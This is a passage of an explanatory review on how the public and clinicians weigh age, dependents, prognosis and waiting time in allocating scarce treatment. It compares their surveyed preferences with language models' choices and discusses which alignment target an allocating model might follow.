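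Which age group people favour may depend on their reasoning. *A qualitative study to understand public views*, an Australian study of health gains for children, cites earlier work by Aki Tsuchiya and colleagues. In that work, people favoured younger patients when they reasoned from fair innings and older ones when they reasoned from efficiency, which includes a person's contribution to society. A 30-year-old worker has lived fewer years than a 60-year-old and contributes more than a five-year-old, so someone who cares about both might put the 30-year-old first.

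### Equal gains in health

Health economists have tried to separate age from the size of the health gain by asking how much a QALY is worth for people of different ages.

In *Weighting and valuing quality-adjusted life-years using stated preference methods*, Baker, Bateman and colleagues (2010) put this question to a nationally representative sample in England, interviewing people at home. The same respondents answered two kinds of question. In discrete choices, they picked which of two groups to treat, given the size of each group's health gain. In matching questions, they said how large one group would have to be for treating it to be as good as treating the other.

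In the discrete choices, patients' age and severity of illness made little difference beyond the QALYs gained. But both had a strong effect in the matching questions, where respondents weighted gains to some groups three to four times as heavily as gains to others.

Five members of the project (Lancsar, Wildman and colleagues, 2011) used choices of this kind in *Deriving distributional weights for QALYs through discrete choice experiments* to calculate how much the health gain would have to change to offset a change in who received it. They concluded that one would generally not weight QALYs, apart from small weights in a few specific cases.

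One group of the English researchers saw merit in both methods, and the other stood by the matching results. The results may differ because discrete choices show the two gains side by side, which encourages people to pick the bigger one, while matching makes them think about the groups and produce their own number. A few very large numbers can also dominate an average, and Baker and colleagues found that the weights depended on how they combined people's answers.

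Later work supports a moderate age weight. In *Reference-dependent age weighting of quality-adjusted life years*, people gave about 1.7 times as much weight to QALYs gained by 20-year-old patients as to those gained by 80-year-olds. The weight did not depend on how long the gains lasted or on whether the illness was mental or physical.

Unlike life-year maximisation, graded fair innings can explain a weight of 1.7 if people dislike inequality enough. On Williams's figures, a 20-year-old's QALYs count 1.12 times as much as an 80-year-old's when *r*, the aversion to inequality, is zero. The weight reaches 1.7 when *r* is about 3.7.

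In rural Bangladesh, life-years seem to explain more of the preference for saving younger people. *Does age matter for the value of life?* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2009) compared two hypotheses about how people choose between programmes, one that only the number of lives saved matters and the other that only the number of life-years does. The value people placed on a saved life fell rapidly with age, and they strongly preferred saving more life-years to saving more lives.

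### Parents and carers

People support priority for patients with dependents in nearly every survey that asks about it, but the level of support varies with the question.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| UK, May–June 2020, 763 people | Treat a patient with three young children, treat a similar patient with no dependents, or toss a coin | 80% chose the parent, 18% the coin |
| UK, June 2020, 525 people | List facts a doctor should and should not consider | 36% listed dependents as relevant, 7% as irrelevant |
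| UK, November–December 2020, 505 people | Rate having several dependents from −3 to +3 | Average +1.06, with 57% in favour and 41% neutral |
| Iran, May–August 2020, 2,043 people | Give a priority to a patient with a child under two | 86% high or very high, 13% equal |

Half as many Britons listed dependents as listed age, but when a second group rated both, dependents scored more than twice as high. People list the factors that come to mind, which can leave out some they consider important when asked about them directly. The difference was more extreme for pregnancy, which only 3% listed but 86% of the second group counted in a patient's favour.

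The surveys in the table don't show how much benefit people would give up for a parent. The two patients in the British choice were otherwise similar, so the 80% could include many people who would consider having children only as a tie-breaker. Participants at public meetings in Washington state in 2008 and 2009 likewise wanted to give children and pregnant women some priority when all other factors were equal. A 2009 telephone survey of 500 Canadians found support for going further and putting adults with dependents among the groups to treat first.

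Chan and colleagues offer two explanations for the support. People may be counting what dependents would lose, which makes saving a parent more beneficial overall. They may also see caring for children or elderly relatives as an essential service, like the work that earns nurses priority. Most respondents who listed dependents gave no reason, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

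Elderly dependents seem to count for less, although the evidence is indirect. Researchers repeatedly showed 52 people one pair of kidney patients. The first patient would gain five years and had no dependents. The second would gain ten years and had two elderly dependents, but 72% of answers favoured the first, who had waited seven years instead of three and was not obese.

### What people say about their reasons

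Interviews give a better idea of why people hold these views. Between January and July 2024, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules. Twenty people are too few to estimate public opinion, but their answers can show the kinds of reasons behind survey responses.

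Almost all participants brought up age without prompting. They argued that younger patients had more life ahead or that surgery was riskier for older ones, and eight used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. These are reasons to maximise benefit, which suggests that many people who favour the young in an ordinary survey would change their minds if they believed the older patient would gain as much.

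Five participants worried about discriminating by age. One said that everyone should be "treated and kept alive", and another preferred to prioritize immediate need. Two wanted a compromise in which only patients much older than the others would lose priority. This compromise resembles a fair-innings threshold, except that it depends on who else needs the kidney. Two people also distrusted predictions of life expectancy, since a young patient might die in an accident soon after the operation.

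Twelve participants wanted to take dependents into account. They said the kidney would then help more people or keep children out of foster care. One spoke of giving slightly more value to "the life that is supporting other lives". Four rejected the idea or were torn about it. Some thought it unfair to people without children, and one pointed out that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will take care of the kidney.

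Even the supporters disagreed about how to count dependents. Three people cared only whether a patient had any, so a second child made no difference. One of them said that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, and didn't want to compare the two cases. Anyone adding up QALYs, by contrast, would count each child's loss separately.

Others cared about the dependents' ages. In one comparison, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years and a patient without would gain 20. One participant chose the first patient because the dependent could grow from a child into a young adult in those 10 years, before the patient died. This reasoning is consistent with giving priority out of concern for the child. Twelve of the 20 participants chose that patient, though the patient had also waited longer and was underweight, while the other was obese.

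During the interview, four participants changed their minds about which facts mattered, two of them about dependents after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Some also distrusted their own judgement and hoped a computer could be more objective, for example because they suspected that having children themselves made them favour parents.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about general policies in some surveys and particular patients in others. *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?* reports little support among a random sample of Germans for considering age at all. At public meetings in Minnesota in 2009, participants opposed rationing ventilators by life expectancy. People can hold these views and still choose a 55-year-old over an 82-year-old when only one can live, because they can object to a general rule without saying who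 should die instead.

Responses also depend on whether people can call a tie. When two British patients differed only slightly, about half or more of respondents tossed a coin. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for an Australian survey about children and adults, sets out a direct test of how much this option matters, in which some respondents will have to choose between two groups of patients and others can say the groups are equivalent.

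Questions about programmes let researchers vary the number of people saved and so measure how much more weight respondents give to some patients than to others. They also keep the patients anonymous, which may make it easier for respondents to pass over older people. A choice between two individuals is closer to the choice a doctor or a model would face.

Self-interest explains little of how people weigh age. Respondents' own age made no difference to the trade-offs that Cropper and colleagues measured, and in the study that found a weight of 1.7, older respondents gave the young more weight than younger respondents did. An American experiment in 2020 is a partial exception, because older participants favoured younger COVID-19 patients only after imagining that they didn't know which patient they would be.

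The effect of culture is harder to assess, because researchers in different countries asked different questions. The Iranian results look more equal than the American ones, but Iranian respondents could give every group a high priority, while Americans had to divide a fixed number of ventilators. The Moral Machine used the same dilemmas everywhere and found a weaker preference for the young in its Eastern cluster of countries.

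Baker and colleagues describe a review of 78 papers published by 2001 on whether some people's QALYs should count for more. Researchers had studied age and dependents, among other factors. Many samples were small, the findings often contradicted one another, and few papers estimated a weight.

### Asking the same people again

People also change their answers over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. The patients differed in how many dependents they had and how many years they would gain, but not in age. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

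When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people hardly ever changed their answer. On the three contested pairs in the larger study, they went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

People seem to change their answers when they find two patients about equally deserving, and carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the more often the person's answer changed.

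People changing their own answers explains only part of the disagreement between them. On one contested pair, the answers split 63% to 37%. If everyone had been equally undecided, each person would have given their own more common answer roughly 65% of the time. They actually did so 86% of the time on average, so most people had a fairly settled view, and those views differed.

These reversals also limit how well anything can predict a person's choices. Someone who knew every respondent's usual answer to that pair would still have been wrong about 14% of the time. If a survey asks each question only once, researchers can't tell reversals from real differences of opinion.

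Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on 89%, so a little over half of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Models of two different people agreed on 73%.

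## What clinicians say and how models compare with them

Unlike most people in these surveys, doctors have to choose between patients at work, and they know more about who is likely to benefit. If their answers to the same questions differ from the public's, a model could disagree with lay respondents and still agree with doctors.

### Prognosis and the waiting list

*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland between December 2013 and May 2014, comparing general practitioners (GPs), medical students, other health professionals and lay people. The survey described three shortages: 100 donor kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people in a flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people. For each shortage, respondents rated nine allocation principles from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally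 just). A rating of 5 or more counted as fair.

Among lay people, 84% thought it fair to give kidneys to the sickest first, and 70% thought it fair to use the waiting list. Among GPs, 80% thought it fair to favour whoever would survive longest with the organ, 75% accepted sickest-first, and 73% accepted a combination of youngest-first, prognosis and a lottery. Neither group thought a lottery alone was fair.

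The table shows GPs' odds of rating a principle as fair, divided by lay people's odds, after adjusting for gender, age, religion, politics and health.

| Principle | Kidneys | Hospital beds | Hip replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Youngest first | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Waiting list | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Sickest first | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.06 (no clear difference) |

An odds ratio of 0.44 would lower support for the waiting list from lay people's 70% to about 50%. GPs were also more willing to accept youngest-first in all three situations, though a majority did so only for kidneys. Some GPs may have been thinking of the years a young patient would gain, since the question did not make the benefit equal for all patients.

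The models in the third kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues differed from lay people in the same direction as the Swiss GPs did, on both years gained and waiting time.

Doctors and the public don't always divide this way. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of 502 people, found that liver patients favoured treating the sickest first, while medical staff tended to favour the patients who would benefit most, as did university staff and students with no medical background.

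Two Israeli surveys found the reverse on waiting time, with experts favouring the patient who had waited longer and the public leaning towards the one with the better chance of success. Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, questioned 604 Jewish Israelis by telephone. Elalouf (2022), in *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, put some of the same choices to 25 people involved in organ allocation, 19 of them doctors. In one choice, the first patient had waited four years and had a 70% chance of a successful transplant, while the second had waited one year and had a 90% chance. The experts preferred the first patient by 60% to 40%, which is only 15 people to 10, and the public preferred the second by 45% to 39%.

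Most respondents in both groups, 84% of the experts and 71.5% of the public, had no preference between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old. In the British triage survey, the age gap was almost the same, but at least 71% chose a 66-year-old over an 82-year-old, even though they could have opted for a coin toss. Both results would make sense if people gave patients lower priority only in old age, but a difference between the two countries might also explain them.

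### Eight candidates for four livers

Doctors and the public can disagree more sharply about particular cases than about principles. In 1997, Neuberger, Adams and colleagues asked 1,000 members of the British public and 200 family doctors to allocate four livers among eight patients. They also sent the questions to 100 gastroenterologists, and 78 returned usable answers (*Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*, 1998).

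The cases came from real referrals. They included a nine-month-old boy, a 68-year-old woman who looked after her 92-year-old father, a prisoner, a heavy drinker with a wife and two young children, and a pregnant 21-year-old with liver cancer who had a one-in-ten chance of a cure.

Neuberger and colleagues ranked the patients by how each group had chosen and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

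ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Here *n* is 8, and identical rankings give a correlation of 1. The public's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the family doctors' and 0.48 with the gastroenterologists'. The rankings typically differed by about one place in the first comparison and just over two in the second. According to Times Higher Education, the public tended to prefer the pregnant woman to the prisoner, who had a better chance of survival, while hospital doctors took "a more medical stance".

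Respondents also picked four of seven criteria for choosing among patients already on the list. The table lists the three each group considered most important, in order.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | age | outcome | waiting time |
| Family doctors | outcome | age | work after the transplant |
| Gastroenterologists | outcome | work after the transplant | liver disease not caused by alcohol |

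"Age" meant priority for children under five, so the answers don't show how either kind of doctor would choose between adults of different ages. Because "work" covered both paid jobs and caring for a family, the doctors' support for it could reflect concern for dependents, a preference for people who earn, or both.

### What health professionals say about dependents

All three groups ranked the drinker low, although he had two children. His case combined fatherhood with drinking, so it is weak evidence of how much the children counted. Krütli and colleagues did not include family duties among their principles.

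In *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) used a better design. They asked 908 British kidney patients and 113 healthcare professionals, along with some carers, donors and donors' relatives, to choose between two transplant candidates at a time. The candidates were 20, 45 or 65 years old and had zero, one or four dependents. They also differed in waiting time, tissue match and other illnesses.

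Clark and colleagues converted each preference into years of waiting. If one more dependent adds 0.3 to a candidate's score and one more year on the list adds 0.1, a dependent is worth three years of waiting. The patients gave dependents a high value, although most had no dependent children or adults themselves. Respondents in the pilot study had objected to counting employment, which they thought unfair to retired people and those too ill to work, whereas Neuberger's doctors had ranked employment near the top.

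The 25 Israeli experts gave less weight to whether a patient has dependents. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its importance at 3.6 on average, compared with 5.2 for age, 5.8 for waiting time and 5.9 for prognosis. They also disagreed more about dependents than about any other factor. This suggests that doctors may care less about dependents than the public does, but 25 people in one country are weak evidence.

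### Age in intensive care

In *U.K. Intensivists’ Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU* (2019), Bassford, Krucien and colleagues also examined how doctors weigh age. They showed 303 senior intensive-care doctors pairs of patient descriptions in 2016. Each description gave eight facts, including the patient's age, how ill the patient was, other diseases, and whether the family wanted the patient admitted.

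Age had the largest influence on admission. Compared with an 89-year-old, a 39-year-old had 12 times the odds of admission and a 66-year-old had five times the odds. A 39-year-old therefore had 2.4 times the odds of a 66-year-old. The log odds fell about twice as fast per year between 66 and 89 as between 39 and 66.

Gandhi and Balas found a similar drop in priority at older ages in gpt-5-chat-latest. A 60-year-old had about 4.3 times the odds of being chosen that a 90-year-old had, close to the doctors' ratio of five for a slightly smaller age gap. But the model treated 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds almost alike, whereas the doctors clearly favoured the younger adults. The comparison is rough because the model was allocating things like home monitoring and was told to assume equal benefit, while the doctors could consider how likely each patient was to recover.

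The patient descriptions given to the doctors already covered other illnesses and how well the patient had been functioning, so age had a separate effect on their decisions. Bassford and colleagues suggest that doctors may use age to judge a patient's capacity to recover and keep doing so even when they have better information. They also consider that doctors may discriminate against older patients, consciously or not.

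Doctors varied widely around the average. About a third decided mainly by age, and another 31% gave age more weight than the other facts. About 17% weighed all eight facts roughly equally, and 18% mostly followed the family's wishes about admission.

Pandemic studies found similar disagreement. In *Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic*, 69% of 50 German specialists named age as a factor in triage and 61% accepted "youngest first". But the doctors in *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* held that age should not limit access to intensive care. As with the public, some of this difference may come from asking about a rule in one study and the factors in a decision in another.

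### Estimating a doctor's priorities from 50 dilemmas

The most direct comparison of current models with doctors concerns values broader than how to allocate scarce treatment. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2. In one dilemma, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want every life-sustaining treatment. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

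GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejecting 60 and editing nearly half of the rest. For each option, Chandak and colleagues recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) four values from medical ethics:

- autonomy, letting patients decide about their own care;
- beneficence, doing what is best for the patient's well-being;
- nonmaleficence, not causing harm that a doctor could have predicted;
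- justice, sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly.

Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. A regression then finds the four weights that best predict the choices:

log-odds of the first option = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second does the opposite. Then Δ_A is 2 and Δ_B is −2. If someone's weights are 0.6 for autonomy and 0.4 for beneficence, the log-odds are 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4, and the formula predicts that they will choose the first option about 60% of the time.

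The last step divides each weight by 0.262, takes the exponential and rescales the results into shares that add up to 100%. The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers.

| Chooser | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
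| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The exponential makes differences between weights look large. GPT 5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but the weights differ by only 0.63. If one option promoted beneficence, the other promoted autonomy and nothing else was at stake, the formula predicts that GPT 5.2 would choose the first option about 65% of the time.

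### Inside the range of individual physicians

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's four shares were from the physicians' pooled shares, and compared that with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models were within the distance that included 95% of the physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were farther away. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it was just inside the 95% limit.

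This test is fairly easy to pass because each physician's shares come from only 50 answers, so chance widens the range across physicians. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the researchers could not rule out equal weights on all four values.

A model can also be within the range overall and still be unusual on one value. Every model gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six of the original 12 gave it a smaller share than any individual physician. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave autonomy 12.9%, compared with the lowest physician's 16.7%, and still passed the overall test.

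The shares also depend heavily on how the options are scored. Eight physicians rescored the options without seeing the original scores, and pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the entries. With the revised scores, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, so it is more reliable than any single share.

### One answer where physicians split

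Each model repeated itself much more than the physicians agreed with one another. Chandak and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its entropy is 0. Nine out of ten gives 0.47, and five out of ten gives 1. The median entropy was 0.855 for physicians, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7, and 0 for 11 of the 12 models.

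As in the kidney experiments, this compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from different people, and a physician who answered the same case ten times might also be very consistent. A hospital that relied on one model would still lose the variety of opinion among its staff. Using several models could restore some of that variety, since the models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did.

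The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians than on other cases. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005. By contrast, the people whom Boerstler and colleagues questioned repeatedly about kidney patients changed their answers mainly on the contested pairs.

Some of the models' consistency could be an artifact of option order. Each physician saw the two options in a random order, but a model saw a given case in the same order all ten times. A tendency to choose the first option in close cases would therefore make a model's answers consistent even without a stable preference between the options.

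Other checks suggest that the content of the cases matters too. Rewording the morally important sentences changed under 9% of three models' answers, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for example by having a patient refuse a treatment instead of wanting it, changed 23%. Without the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of answers.

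### Matching one doctor's choices

An earlier study, Kohane's *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), tried to change a model's priorities as well as measure them. Kohane had GPT-4o write 1,800 short patient descriptions and drew 200 pairs from them. Kohane, a physician who later worked on the study by Chandak and colleagues, decided which patient in each pair should get the earlier appointment. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced, all since superseded, then chose between the same pairs.

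Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini scored 0.23 and the other two models each scored 0.17. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, Gemini matched the doctor in about 62% of pairs and the other two in about 59%. On the pairs marked as hard, no model scored above 0.11.

Next, the models saw 100 of the doctor's other decisions and tried the 200 pairs again. Kohane summed up the effect in an "Alignment Compliance Index":

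index = change in agreement with the doctor + change in agreement between the model's own runs

Some models that did well before seeing the examples did worse afterward. In another test, a small change to the target, giving priority to everyone with eye pain, greatly altered which models performed best.

The index can be misleading because it rises when a model becomes more consistent, whether or not its answers are right. If a model's agreement with the doctor falls by 0.05 while agreement between its runs rises by 0.20, the index is still +0.15.

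Kohane's examples also show why a model's agreement with a doctor is weak evidence of how it weighs age. A two-week-old with heart valve disease would usually come before a 50-year-old with the same condition, but a six-year-old with slightly abnormal cholesterol would probably come after a 50-year-old with an untreated cholesterol problem. A model could match both choices by judging urgency alone.

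### The missing comparison on age and dependents

The justice share in the study by Chandak and colleagues has a similar limitation. It combines every kind of fairness in one number, and someone must first decide which option in each case is fair. Two people could have the same justice share even if one thinks it just to give a bed to a 30-year-old, who has had fewer years of life, and the other thinks it just to ignore age. A model's share of 14% therefore doesn't show how it would choose between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, or between a parent and a patient without children.

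No published study appears to compare models with clinicians directly on age or dependency weighting, but most of the materials for one exist. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?* (Street, Street and Flynn, 2021), members of the Australian public chose between intensive-care patients who differed in age, occupation, caregiver status, earlier health and prognosis. Researchers could give similar choices to intensive-care doctors and current models. They would need to state how many healthy years each patient would gain, include patients aged 30, 60, 75 and 90, and make some patients the only carer of a young child.

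The results should be compared as trade-offs, because a more consistent chooser gets larger weights even when its priorities are the same. Suppose that, for doctors, being a child's only carer adds 0.4 to the log-odds of selection and each extra year of benefit adds 0.2, while for a model the figures are 4 and 2. Both treat being the carer as worth two years of benefit, but if two patients would gain the same number of years, the doctors choose the carer 60% of the time and the model 98%.

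For a model that always gives the same answer to the same pair, researchers would instead compare how large a benefit makes the model and the doctors switch from one patient to the other. The safeguards described earlier, such as showing pairs in both orders and offering a lottery, apply here too. Asking doctors about the same pairs more than once would also show how much of their disagreement comes from settled differences of opinion and how much from individual doctors changing their minds.

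## Choosing what an allocating model should be aligned to

Even a complete comparison of models with doctors and the public would not show whose preferences a model should match, if anyone's. The possible alignment targets are easiest to compare on a single case. A hospital can treat only one of two patients, and both will die without treatment. One is 35 and has a young child, the other is 65 and has no children, and both would gain the same number of healthy years from treatment.

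The principles give different results for this pair, and so do the targets. Life-year maximisation leaves the patients tied unless it also counts what the child would lose. Prioritarianism favours the 35-year-old. A fair-innings principle favours the 35-year-old only if the threshold lies between the patients' ages, so a threshold of 70 produces another tie.

| Target | What the model does |
|---|---|
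| The public's majority choice | Treats the parent every time |
| The public's spread of answers | Treats the parent in most such cases and the 65-year-old in some |
| Clinicians' judgement | Probably treats the parent, mainly because of age |
| A rule adopted by an accountable body | Depends on the rule |
| Clinical facts alone | Finds a tie and needs a second rule to break it |
| A lottery or referral to a human | Gives even chances, or makes no choice |

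### The majority's choice

The British triage survey did not include this pair, but most of its respondents favoured much younger patients when the benefits were equal, and parents over similar patients without dependents. The 35-year-old is both much younger and a parent, so a large majority would probably choose that patient.

One reason to follow the public's preferences is that the public pays for hospitals and donates organs. Another is that a model will have some priorities whether or not anyone chose them. Dickerson and colleagues warn of "stakeholder mismatch", in which a model's behaviour reflects quirks of its training or its developer's assumptions instead of the values of the people it affects.

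However, a choice isn't right just because most people prefer it, and a survey counts prejudices and considered judgements in the same way. One respondent might choose the parent out of concern for the child, which the 65-year-old could accept as a reason, while another might choose the parent because they think people without children matter less.

Defenders of this target can reply that developers should use people's considered views, not their raw choices. The Moral Machine's players favoured high-status characters in their choices but often asked for equality when they used the sliders. A developer could keep only the preferences people still hold after reflection and drop any that the law forbids. That would be a better target, but somebody would have to decide what to drop, and people disagree about whether age should count.

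Public preferences also differ between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster of countries than elsewhere, so a model sold worldwide can't match every country unless its users can adjust it. Even within one country, people's answers depend on the options they are given, as Bigman and Gray found when they let people ask for equal treatment. Before training a model on the majority's answer, a developer has to choose the country, the question and the list of possible answers, and any of these choices can change the result.

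### Matching the spread of answers

Some researchers want models to reflect moral disagreement instead of settling it. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), whose scheme Chandak and colleagues apply to medicine, distinguish three forms of this "pluralistic alignment":

- Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the full range of reasonable answers;
- steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request;
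- distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

An Overton model would set out the case for each patient and leave the choice to the staff. A steerable model would choose the 35-year-old for a hospital that uses a fair-innings threshold of 60, and draw lots for a hospital committed to equal chances. A distributional model would treat the 35-year-old in perhaps 80% of such cases and the 65-year-old in the other 20%.

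The best argument for the distributional form is that the same kind of choice is made many times. Suppose 1,000 pairs like this one arise in a country each year, and the doctors who decide them split 80 to 20 against the 65-year-old. About 200 of the 65-year-olds get treatment. If every hospital uses the same model and it always gives the majority's answer, none do. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model used without checks would amplify its own values in this way. Dickerson and colleagues add that a model that always gives one answer makes its decisions harder to contest, because it hides the disagreement among reasonable people.

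When every hospital uses the same model, a mistaken view about who should get treatment affects all patients at once, rather than only some of them, as it does when doctors disagree. Consistency is still usually good, because treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty.

Copying the spread of opinion is a problem because the share of people who prefer a patient doesn't measure the strength of that patient's claim. If everyone thinks the parent's claim is only very slightly stronger than the 65-year-old's, they all choose the parent, and a model that matches them gives the 65-year-old no chance. If opinion is split, the model will treat one 65-year-old and turn away another in the same position, and nobody can give the second a reason.

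A weighted lottery also treats identical patients differently, so randomness alone can't be what is wrong with variation in a model's answers. But somebody sets a lottery's odds and can publish and defend them. A hospital that wants the minority view to count would do better to hold an open lottery than to rely on the model's variation.

People's unstable answers cause a further problem, because they distort the spread even when they leave the majority intact. Suppose 80% of people have a settled preference for the parent, but everyone gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, about the rate that Boerstler and colleagues found for contested pairs. The share who choose the parent in a survey is then

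0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.72

A model matched to this survey would treat 280 of the 1,000 older patients instead of 200 because some respondents changed their minds. Researchers could correct for this by asking each person several times, but most surveys ask only once.

Current models are far from matching the spread of human judgements. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real-life moral dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgements only where most people agreed, and the match got sharply worse as disagreement grew.

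### Clinicians' judgement

Doctors would probably also choose the 35-year-old. British intensive-care doctors strongly favoured younger patients, though limited evidence suggests that doctors give less weight than the public does to whether a patient has dependents.

Doctors are better than the public at judging whether a description of patients is believable. If a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old would gain the same number of years from treatment, the younger patient must be seriously ill in some other way, and a doctor would want to know how. Doctors also answer to patients and professional bodies for their decisions.

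Once we accept that patients would benefit equally, choosing between them is no longer a medical question. Medical training gives no special authority on whether being 30 years older, or having a child at home, should affect a person's claim to treatment. A model that copies doctors' choices also lacks much of what makes people trust doctors. Chandak and colleagues point out that society lets clinicians make value judgements because Hippocratic ethics binds them, and that there is no similar basis for trusting an algorithm.

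Doctors see the results of their choices in a way that survey respondents don't, and facts and values may be hard to separate at the bedside. These are good reasons to consult doctors about a rule, but weaker reasons to train a model to imitate them, because they disagree so much that somebody would still have to choose which doctors to copy. Their expertise is better used to estimate how much patients would benefit, since researchers can check those estimates against what later happens.

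### Clinical facts alone

A model could also consider only need, prognosis and expected benefit. In their audit of GPT-5, Gandhi and Balas found preferences about race and occupation that no hospital had asked for. This target is appealing because it would rule out such preferences.

Some moral traditions also support this target. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) describes the deontological view, on which actions can be wrong whatever their results and nobody may weigh one human life against another. On that view, neither youth nor parenthood makes a patient's life more worth saving.

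Critics can object that this target only looks neutral. Leaving out age means rejecting both fair innings and lifetime prioritarianism. Leaving out the child means giving the child's loss no weight, which du Toit and Millum consider incompatible with equal concern. Defenders can reply that every rule takes some position, and that this one at least keeps hospitals from judging how people live. That reply is convincing for grooming, occupation and donations, but less so for a child whose own health is at stake.

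Telling a model to ignore a fact may not be enough. The models that Wu and Xiao tested relied on numbers that were useless for predicting a patient's risk. Removing such facts from the record would be safer, but doctors need a patient's age to estimate the benefit of treatment. A hospital could instead split the task between two systems. One would see the full record and estimate each patient's benefit, and the other would see only the estimates and choose whom to treat. Our two patients would have equal estimates, so the hospital would need another rule to choose between them.

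### A rule that an accountable body has adopted

Engel and colleagues argue for this target in discussing judges who use language models. The law often departs from popular opinion for good reason, but they argue that democratically legitimate bodies should decide when to do so, not model designers. For a hospital, that body might be a legislature, a health ministry or a transplant authority. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, defends a "law-first approach" to AI alignment in general.

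The law already limits what such a body can adopt. In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which covers most hospitals. It allows exceptions, for example where a programme needs to consider age to operate normally or meet a statutory objective. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits age discrimination against adults in services, including health care, unless the provider can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither Act makes parenthood or childlessness a protected characteristic.

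Under either Act, the easiest way to justify favouring a younger patient is to argue that age predicts how well treatment will work. Our two patients have equal expected benefits, so a hospital that chose the 35-year-old for being younger would instead have to defend something like fair innings as an aim in itself.

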